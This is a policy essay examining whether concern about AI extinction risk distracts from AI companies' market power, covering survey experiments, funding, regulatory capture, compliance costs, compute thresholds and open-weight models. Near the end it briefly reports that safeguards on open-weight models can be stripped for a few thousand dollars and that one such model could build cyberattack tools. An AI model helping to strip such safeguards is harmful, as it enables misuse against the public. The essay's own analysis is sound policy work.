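Many critics of AI safety work think it distracts from harms AI companies cause today, including their hold over the market. *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute's report on the AI industry, makes this case. It criticizes a "misplaced focus" on the moral puzzles of hypothetical worlds and on whether particular products are good or bad. It argues that people should instead ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, tied to Microsoft's monopoly, is good for society.

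One chapter, *The AGI Mythology*, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because a goal that large takes priority over everything else. It thinks warnings of extinction have much the same effect, and that they make flawed systems look all-powerful, feed the idea of an arms race with China, and reduce policy to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

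AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, has made two different arguments on this question. In one, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) blame longtermism for drawing attention away from present harms. They define longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions. On this view, a 1% chance of saving a trillion future people is worth ten billion lives, more than everyone now alive, and so outweighs any present harm. Loi and colleagues accept that work on near and distant risks could in theory be mutually useful, but think this fails when one side's calculations always override the other's concerns.

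Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses AI executives of pursuing the same goal as the tobacco industry by the opposite method. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. AI executives, in Kayser-Bril's account, warn that their products could end civilisation, which makes current problems look minor and makes the companies look like the only ones who can control what they have built.

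Two academic papers apply the claim specifically to economic power. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) says policy attention and funding have already been diverted, and counts the concentration of computing power among the real dangers. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) lists the centralisation of power among the questions that debate about extinction pushes aside.

### Three versions of the claim

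"Distraction" can refer to the public, to legislators and funders, or to a strategy by companies. Each version needs its own evidence.

If stories about AI causing human extinction distract the public from present problems, people who read such stories should worry less about monopoly than similar people who didn't. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to read them or not.

The claim about legislators and funders is that some hearings, bills and grants would have dealt with market power if nobody had worried about catastrophe. This is harder to test because nobody can observe how a foundation would have spent its money in that case. The claim about companies requires evidence of intent, such as internal documents, and separate evidence that the tactic worked.

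Loi and colleagues are right that safety work receives "outsized resources". In 2025 it got at least 800 times as much philanthropic money as work explicitly about AI market power. But this ratio doesn't show crowding out, which would mean that a rise in one causes a fall in the other. If Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had not funded AI safety, they might have given the money to global health, and the eight European fellowships on market power would still have received $479,000.

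### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through the survey platform Prolific for three online experiments in 2024, and nobody took part twice. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

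One group of participants read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause a given outcome ("capability"), how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened ("impact"). The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines on each rating.

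| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in average rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
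| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold about three would look significant by chance even if all were false.

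Only one of the seven results on immediate harms suggests distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted p-value just above the significance threshold. The drop didn't reappear in the third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement, whereas the second used one statement per category. The third study's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the change, so a fall of 0.42 among its American participants is unlikely. It included no Britons, so there could still be an effect in Britain.

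In every group of the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The results are much less informative about market power. The harms Hoes and Gilardi name are bias, misinformation, job losses and ethical problems, and they report no result for monopoly or the power of AI companies. People can picture losing a job more easily than a cloud contract that keeps a startup from changing supplier, and a concern that few people hold strongly might be easier to displace.

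The experiments also leave out the most plausible cause of distraction, which is limited space. Participants can rate every harm highly, but newspapers have limited room on the front page and committees have limited hearing days. Because the control group read nothing, the comparison shows what an extinction story adds to a reader's worries, but not what happens when an editor runs that story instead of one about Nvidia. The first two studies also asked participants to rank risks and sign a petition, which is closer to a forced choice, but the published results concentrate on the ratings. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals that doesn't settle what happens to funding and regulation.

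### Worry and attention can move separately

Psychologists have long suspected that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new threat reduces concern about old ones. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during the pandemic. Concern about climate change declined little between the surveys. But the researchers also examined about 124 million British tweets and found that people were tweeting less about climate change, the British Psychological Society reported.

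In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) also found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it didn't. If attention to AI risks and worry about them work the same way, Hoes and Gilardi could be right that people stay worried about present harms, and AI Now could also be right that people discuss them less. The analogy is limited because a pandemic disrupts daily life far more than a debate about AI does.

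Extinction shows little sign of having taken over public discussion of AI, at least outside the United States. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined opinion pieces and other argumentative texts in Sweden and found more emphasis on short-term risks after the release of ChatGPT, with long-term risks rarely present. *From paperclips to bombs* found that even users of a web forum known for its interest in extinction moved towards tangible risks, such as malware and bombs, after ChatGPT appeared. Extinction may also be ineffective at holding attention. *From catastrophic to concrete*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations and two partners, concludes that campaigns centred on extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long.

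### Before and after the surge of 2023

Concern about extinction rose sharply in spring 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development the same month, and in May hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year Grunewald, whose forum study Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) cite in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, checked whether people working on current harms had lost attention or money as a result. The study used five kinds of evidence:

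| Indicator | What Grunewald found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | President Biden's October 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Three of the four risk roundtables at Britain's AI Safety Summit were about subjects related to extinction. | One order and one summit |
| Google searches | Interest in critics such as Timnit Gebru and groups such as AI Now held steady or grew. | General interest in AI was also growing |
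| Twitter followers | Critics of AI companies gained followers at least as fast as before. | Popularity isn't policy influence |
| Grants | The Ford and MacArthur foundations made major grants to three groups working on current harms, and in November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work. | Some grants may predate the surge, and the promise had no timetable |
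| Climate policy | Grunewald was unsure whether concern about climate change had drawn attention away from air pollution. | An analogy from another field, where the trends fit either answer |

Grunewald also estimated how searches about extinction risk affected searches about other AI subjects, allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about extinction risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most other effects were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The estimates are causal only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, and Grunewald acknowledged that something probably did. An event such as a Senate hearing could increase interest in several AI subjects at once and hide a trade-off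 between them.

None of the five indicators isolates market power. AI Now's search traffic comes closest, but AI Now also works on labour, surveillance and the climate. The study also stopped in November 2023, before most of the growth in safety funding. Grunewald disclosed working in AI governance and feeling closer to the people worried about extinction.

Pledges for work on current harms and other public-interest aims have grown alongside money for safety. The Humanity AI foundations promised $500 million for such work in October 2025, though hardly any of it has gone to work on competition among AI providers. The FTC ordered its study of cloud partnerships in January 2024, only months after the surge in concern about extinction. The agency's chair at the time was committed to antitrust enforcement and might have ordered the study anyway, but concern about extinction clearly didn't prevent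 it.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who had made the distraction argument, has since said he was wrong. He pointed to several times since the 2023 executive order when safety advocates and critics of current harms benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

### The argument in steps

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, restated the distraction argument as an argument from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies focus discussion on the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from real harms today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential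 risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear about AI, and some of the new money could pay for work on current problems. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, as they were in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the dangers. Swoboda and colleagues answer the claim that companies steer discussion towards the future by noting that Google withdrew Gemini's image generator in 2024 over a current problem, its biased and inaccurate pictures.

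Their evidence on legislation has held up least well. They noted that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier safety law, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own, so some politicians now legislate about future AI. That still doesn't amount to displacement, because California and New York also passed competition laws on pricing software in 2025, the same year as their safety laws, although neither competition law addresses the power of AI providers.

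The second premise assumes that attention is fixed, so more for one subject must mean less for another. Swoboda and colleagues reject this as a general rule but accept that some trade-offs may exist. For example, a developer worried about bias might focus on cleaning training data, which would do little against a system that escapes control. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, which is fair for the harms they discuss. But they rely on Grunewald for much of the evidence on attention and funding, so the two works are not independent. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

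### Did companies plan it?

Kayser-Bril's case rests mainly on timing and inconsistency. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them paused. Official documents on AI risk from the United States in 2016 and Europe in 2021 didn't mention the collapse of society. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the May statement on extinction, and seconds later praised voluntary American rules that the companies had helped design. Kayser-Bril adds that von der Leyen later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

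The release of ChatGPT could also explain the timing. It came between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, and it alarmed many people who had no financial stake in AI. The signatories of the May statement included academics, politicians and civil society figures as well as executives. The AI Act also became stricter on general-purpose models during the supposed distraction. Its final text has rules for these models that the Commission's 2021 draft lacked, with extra duties for the most powerful ones.

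Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* says that the loudest warnings come from the people building the systems. Some do, but Geoffrey Hinton and Jacob Coxon gave up jobs at AI companies to make theirs. Much of the industry has also stopped using the warnings to ask for rules. By 2025, Sam Altman had gone from proposing licences to urging light regulation, and in 2026 a political network backed by OpenAI's president campaigned against a co-author of New York's safety law. If fear of extinction reliably protected AI companies from regulation, they would have little reason to fight the laws that this fear produced.

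The change of message fits a weaker version of the accusation, that executives use whichever story suits them at the time. Kayser-Bril considers this more likely than a secret plan. Internal memos that came out in lawsuits did much to prove the case against the tobacco companies, but Kayser-Bril cites no such document from an AI company.

### How one concern could feed the other

Fear of powerful AI could also increase interest in who owns it. If a model could help design a weapon or run much of the economy, it matters a great deal whether three or thirty companies control such models. Psychologists call the tendency of one worry to raise others "affect generalisation". *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes it as a rival prediction to the finite pool of worry, with mixed evidence so far. The first Hoes and Gilardi study fits affect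 generalisation, since people who read about extinction also became more convinced that AI could cause immediate harm.

Some researchers treat the two concerns as one. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) draws on work about AI and concentrated power by both political economists and AI safety researchers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts used the same scale to estimate the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation and from dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, which did more than most to publicise extinction risk, has also funded projects on how AI concentrates power.

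Campaigners make a political version of the argument. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who fear AI bias and those who fear extinction have the same opponents, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, and should form a coalition against them. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review in Jacobin, similarly argues from the socialist left that managing AI's dangers will require taking on the industry's concentrated power.

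Senators have sometimes connected safety and market power. At the May 2023 hearing where Altman proposed licences, during the surge in attention to catastrophic risk, Cory Booker raised the small number of companies in control. The hearing gave him the chance to put the point to Altman in public. But a remark at a safety hearing takes almost no committee time, and staff who have time for only one major project might still choose a safety bill over a full investigation of cloud contracts.

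### A test for crowding out

Dated records could show whether attention to catastrophic risk crowds out attention to market power. Researchers would list bills, hearings and grants from at least two years before a surge in concern about catastrophe to two years after it, and label each one as safety, market power or mixed by its stated subject. They would need to add general antitrust bills and hearings that affect AI companies, because the AGORA archive omits most of them. For hearings, they would need to count minutes of questioning on each subject to avoid missing exchanges like Booker's.

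The test should use amounts, because shares would be misleading. If a foundation raises its safety grants from $10 million to $90 million and keeps its market-power grants at $10 million, market power's share of the total falls from half to a tenth even though its funding hasn't changed.

It also needs a comparison group, such as committees or funders that worked on market power before the surge but didn't take up catastrophic risk afterwards. The estimated effect is (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀), where A is the amount of market-power work in the group that took up catastrophic risk, B is the amount in the comparison group, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the surge. Suppose hearings on market power rise from four hours a year to six in the first group and from four to ten in the comparison group. The estimate is 2 − 6 = −4 hours a year, which is evidence of crowding out, even though a before-and-after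 count for the first group alone would show an increase.

| Change in market-power work after the surge | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Falls, or grows more slowly, where safety work grew | Substitution |
| Grows fastest where safety work grew | Joint growth |
| Changes equally in both groups | Another cause, such as an election |

The comparison works only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand. For grants, the most useful funders to study are those that could have funded either subject. Coefficient Giving is a poor test because it had little competition funding to cut. Ford, Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations have all paid for work on corporate power, so it would be much stronger evidence of substitution if those grants fell while their safety grants rose.

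Crowding out is hard to detect mainly because so few federal documents mention power centralisation. There were 21 over six years, or about 3.5 a year. Even if that average never changed, chance alone would produce two or fewer in roughly one year out of three, so a low count in a single year would be weak evidence of crowding out. Counting minutes of testimony and staff hours would give researchers more data, though agencies seldom publish staff hours.

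Coxon's resignation in September 2026 set off a second surge in attention to catastrophic risk that can be dated exactly. Researchers could compare what members of Congress said about AI competition in the weeks before and after it, with their statements on competition in other industries as a control. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face and the midterm campaign fell in the same period and would complicate the results. Researchers could also use Amazon's cloud outage in October 2025 to test whether the reverse happened, with a scare about dependence on one provider reducing attention to safety. Another test will be possible in January 2027, when new committee chairs start dividing up a limited number of hearing days. Researchers who publish their predictions before then couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

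## How safety rules affect competition, and how competition affects safety

A law written to address safety can affect market power, and vice versa, even if concern about safety takes no attention away from market power. Testing, audits and paperwork cost money, and part of that cost is the same however many customers a developer has.

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm that earns $50 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. The cost is fixed, like the cost of training a model, so the cost per user falls as the number of users grows. Compliance costs $50 per user if the smaller firm has 100,000 users, and five cents per user if the larger firm has 100 million. A safety rule can therefore strengthen the tendency towards natural monopoly even if nobody who wrote it wanted to protect large firms.

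### What compliance costs in practice

The few published American estimates of compliance costs are well below $5 million a year. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models and owners of very large computing clusters report to it every quarter. It expected up to 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on this. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculated that this is 333 hours per company, or about $33,000 at $100 an hour for a lawyer's time. Trade associations objected that 5,000 hours was far too low, and one executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. The highest of these figures is 1.6% of revenue for a firm with $50 million in revenue.

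These numbers are weak evidence. The executive runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. Rinehart also had three chatbots act as a compliance officer, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. When federal auditors reviewed 200 official paperwork estimates, they found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

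European estimates are higher, but they concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not general-purpose models. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the European Commission expected its AI Act to add 6–10% to investment in such systems, and an earlier study for the Commission put the cost at up to 17% of development costs. If every project cost 17% more, large and small developers would bear the same relative burden. But *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an upper estimate of €400,000 for some types of system, which would be a bigger problem for a startup because it could exceed the cost of building a simple product.

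Privacy law provides better evidence because researchers could observe what happened. Google's chief executive has cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as a template for AI rules, and Vipra and Korinek report that some analysts think it helped large technology firms, which could more easily afford to comply. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology vendors for EU visitors fell by 15% in the week after enforcement began in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. The websites themselves chose which vendors to drop, which suggests that a rule can also favour large firms by making customers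 cautious.

### Thresholds and their edges

Legislators can spare small firms the heaviest safety duties by writing a size threshold into the law. California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million, which includes affiliates' revenue, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). A firm with $50 million in total revenue would therefore owe none of the law's heaviest duties. Counting affiliates stops a large company from escaping those duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

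A compute threshold alone exempts most startups from the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compliance will be a small fraction of development costs for any company that crosses one. The American estimates support this, since $815,500 is less than 0.1% of a $1 billion training run. But the exemption in SB 53 is only partial. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

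Size is only a rough guide to danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between the qualities that should bring closer scrutiny and those officials can measure. For instance, a company can use distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs, to get much of the large model's ability with far less computing. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered such models only if their developers had spent at least $100 million on computing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). It would not have covered a startup with a powerful distilled model and a small budget.

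Rules that apply above a compute threshold can discourage safety work. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, 2024) recommends methods that let a model indicate how unsure it is of an answer, but these methods take extra computing. One common method trains several copies of a model and checks where they disagree. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train one copy. Training five would take 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the developer could face stricter rules than a rival that trained only one. Regulators could avoid this by not counting computing used only for safety, but companies would then have a reason to relabel ordinary training as safety work.

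A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies as chips improve. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, made this objection in October to a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that the draft sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while leading models are near 10²⁷. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

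That is a long way off. The EU already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count showing that probably only 12 developers have crossed it, seven of them American and one European. Sacks is right about the direction, though, because cheaper computing brings a fixed threshold within reach of more developers. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $10 million in four years. The remedy is to raise the threshold regularly, and SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates every year.

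Fines can take a larger share of AI revenue from large firms than from small ones. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would be about $8.5 billion for Microsoft. Nagrath, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, puts Microsoft's projected annual AI revenue at $13 billion, so the fine could take 65% of it. A company that sells only AI models would risk 3% of its AI revenue. Nagrath considers this unfair to American companies. The difference also partly offsets the largest providers' advantage in compliance costs, which is a benefit to anyone worried about their market power.

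### Do leading developers want rules that keep rivals out?

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation and get it designed for their benefit. Governments can give an industry subsidies, fix its prices, restrict substitutes for its products or control who may enter the market. Established firms have good reason to prefer entry controls, because new rivals would otherwise arrive to share any subsidy. These firms usually win because each has a lot at stake and they are few enough to organise. Consumers lose far more in total, but each loses too little to make a campaign worthwhile.

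Stigler tested the theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where most rail freight travelled too far for trucks to compete. Other organised groups could therefore sometimes win against the railways.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, is the classic case of a regulator controlling entry to a market. It approved no new major carrier in 40 years, according to *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News. The column warns that AI companies could control their regulators in the same way. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says capture is easier in AI because the field changes rapidly, resources are concentrated and regulators know less than the companies. Officials who need technical advice have to get it from people with an interest in the answer.

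Critics on the right and left accuse today's AI developers of using safety rules to their own advantage. Writing from the right, Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big companies don't need to capture these regulations because they created them. Writing from the left, Noah (2026) argues in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that AI needs regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it. Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some members of Congress have similar suspicions. The former diplomat James Andrew Lewis told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Anthropic gave the $40 million to Public First Action in two gifts, the second in July.

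The usual reply is that leading developers have opposed binding rules at least as often as they have asked for them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic opposed the original text but later wrote that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed its costs. It then endorsed SB 53, which *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) calls far weaker than SB 1047. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's annual outside audits, its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and its penalties based on computing costs.

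AI companies are divided over regulation, which rules out the idea that the whole industry wants costly rules to keep startups out. In 2026 Anthropic and a network backed by OpenAI's president funded opposite sides of the same campaign. SB 53 would also do little to keep startups out, since they are exempt from its main duties. When New York was considering its RAISE Act, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised its definitions as too broad, raising concerns that it might affect smaller developers, according to the Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*.

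A single company could still seek an advantage. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei has again asked Congress to apply Anthropic's proposals to all frontier developers, and that other companies have received them coldly. Anthropic may sincerely fear catastrophe and also gain from rules it already follows. Whether it would accept a higher compute threshold, as Sacks proposes, is a better test than its motive. A higher threshold would exempt smaller developers without changing the duties of the largest, so refusing it without a safety reason would support the charge of regulatory capture.

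There is better evidence that large firms lobby to shift duties onto other companies. Vipra and Korinek report that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the EU to regulate the businesses that build products on general-purpose models rather than the models' developers. Many of these businesses are small. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that high compliance costs could drive them out of the market, and that they may not have enough access to the underlying model to make it safe.

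Moving duties downstream can also make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyzes a theoretical market in which one company builds a general-purpose model, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. If a weak safety standard applies only to the specialist, the first company can do less safety work and leave the specialist to meet the minimum. The finished product may then be less safe than it would have been with no standard. A stronger standard that covers both companies can leave both better off. The result is theoretical, but it describes a case in which the rule large developers prefer would harm both safety and competition.

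Licensing carries the greatest risk of repeating the airline case. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A regulator under pressure from established developers could approve their models quickly and keep a newcomer waiting. A six-month delay would be expensive for Google but could bankrupt a startup paying for its computing every month.

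Another way to limit capture is to have private firms check AI companies. Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposed that governments license private regulators and make AI companies buy their services. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that a company would find it hard to collude with many such regulators, but also that the reward for being first to market might outweigh any incentive a government could offer them. A proposed sequel to New York's RAISE Act would similarly require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

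A market for private auditors may not work well at the frontier because there are too few developers to hire them. If 12 developers each hire one of six auditors, each auditor has two clients on average and could lose half its income if it gives one of them a failing audit. A state could reduce the pressure to pass clients by assigning auditors to companies and setting the auditors' fees.

### How rivalry can make AI less safe

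Competition can push a developer to release a model too early. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two more months of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%, and that an accident would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. Testing would save the developer an expected $200 million (2% of $10 billion) and society as a whole $2 billion (2% of $100 billion).

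If the developer has no rival and delaying release for testing costs it $100 million in sales, it will wait. If a rival is about to launch a similar model and could take customers worth $1 billion, it will release immediately. Most of that $1 billion would only move from one company to the other, so society gets a much riskier product for little benefit. If a law makes both companies test for two months, neither can overtake the other, and waiting again costs each about $100 million. Companies could also agree to wait, but competition law may prevent this.

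Monopoly solves this problem only when delaying release costs the provider little. If the delay cost a sole provider $500 million, it would also release early, because it ignores the $90 billion that an accident would cost other people. A safety rule can correct that even when the provider has no rivals.

Egan and colleagues found in card data that American households switched AI services more often when a rival released a major model. This supports one step in the argument, that a developer can lose customers by launching late. The data do not show that any company cut its testing for that reason. In Gan's model, moving computing from customers to safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Rivalry also makes this harder to do, because customers who get slower service can leave.

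Market power in chips could also affect safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe a race in which companies divide their spending between performance and safety. When the companies are alike, more expensive computing makes them safer only if extra spending raises performance faster than it raises safety, and makes them less safe if safety responds faster. Nobody has measured which is true of today's AI models, so this result is not a reason to welcome high chip prices. They also found that a large enough subsidy to one company could make disaster very unlikely, because that company would no longer need to race, but a government that did this would be deliberately creating a dominant provider.

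### How concentration cuts both ways

Vipra and Korinek accept that a market with few developers has some safety advantages. A regulator can watch three laboratories more closely than thirty, and a company without close rivals has more time to test. They write that a monopoly may be preferable to breakneck competition if the leading developer is responsible. But the developer would have to stay responsible, and they point out that the desire for profit can work against a company's stated safety goals.

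They also describe how concentration could speed up dangerous progress, with fewer companies competing but each advancing faster. A few companies with monopoly profits can pay for larger training runs than many companies with thin margins. They may also use their buying power to get scarce chips and engineers on better terms.

The oversight that a concentrated market makes possible may be weaker than it looks, because large profits also pay for lobbying, and a company that depends on one product has much to lose from a strict regulator. Vipra and Korinek worry that developers might evaluate one another's models and agree to be lenient, which would be easier among three companies than among thirty.

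A final drawback is that one failure can do much more damage. If thousands of hospitals, banks and shops use versions of one model, all of them may inherit the same error or security flaw, and every version would stop working at once if the provider cut off access. Amazon's cloud outage in October 2025 and the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026 had this effect on a smaller scale.

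Vipra and Korinek therefore recommend strict safety standards for the largest developers, much like those for public utilities, together with competition policy that keeps the market open to new firms. Similarly, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create an expert agency and to deal with the older markets that AI depends on, such as data, cloud computing, search engines and app stores. An agency with its own engineers would depend less on companies for advice, but a single agency with power over the whole industry would also be an obvious target for lobbyists.

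### Open-weight models

The two aims are hardest to reconcile in open-weight models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on American servers. These models handle about 80,000 guest and host conversations a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb has paid no Chinese developer for them and can keep using its current version if Alibaba raises prices or closes its service, so Alibaba has much less power over Airbnb than a closed provider has over its customers. Airbnb still has to pay for computing, so open weights do little to reduce the power of chip and cloud companies.

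Anyone who can download a model can also remove its safeguards. In a November 2026 report signed by their Republican chairs, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China warned that removing them from the newest model by Zhipu, a Chinese developer, would take only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An American developer had found that this model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The model's ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which its American developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

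The chairs also fear dependence on Chinese models. Chinese developers sell at a loss with state support, their newer licences require some large customers to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. This resembles predatory pricing, in which a company sells below cost until its rivals leave and then raises its prices. The chairs compare it to the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. The comparison overstates the danger for a company like Airbnb, which could keep using its current model while replacing it over some months. It fits better for a company that needs each new version or no longer knows which of its products contain a Chinese model.

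The committees' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open-weight models (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Their security investigation also examined a question about market power: whether American companies have to choose between expensive proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). In September, The Star reported that Congress was already working on a bill to promote American open-source models (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

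These proposals address dependence much better than misuse. Barring Airbnb from using Zhipu's model would not stop a criminal from downloading it, and the safeguards on an equally capable American model with published weights would be just as easy to remove. A wide ban would also remove the cheapest alternative to closed American models. Chinese open-weight models already do a large share of the work on Vercel's gateway. If customers had to move that work to closed models before comparable American open models existed, they would pay more and the closed providers would gain market power.

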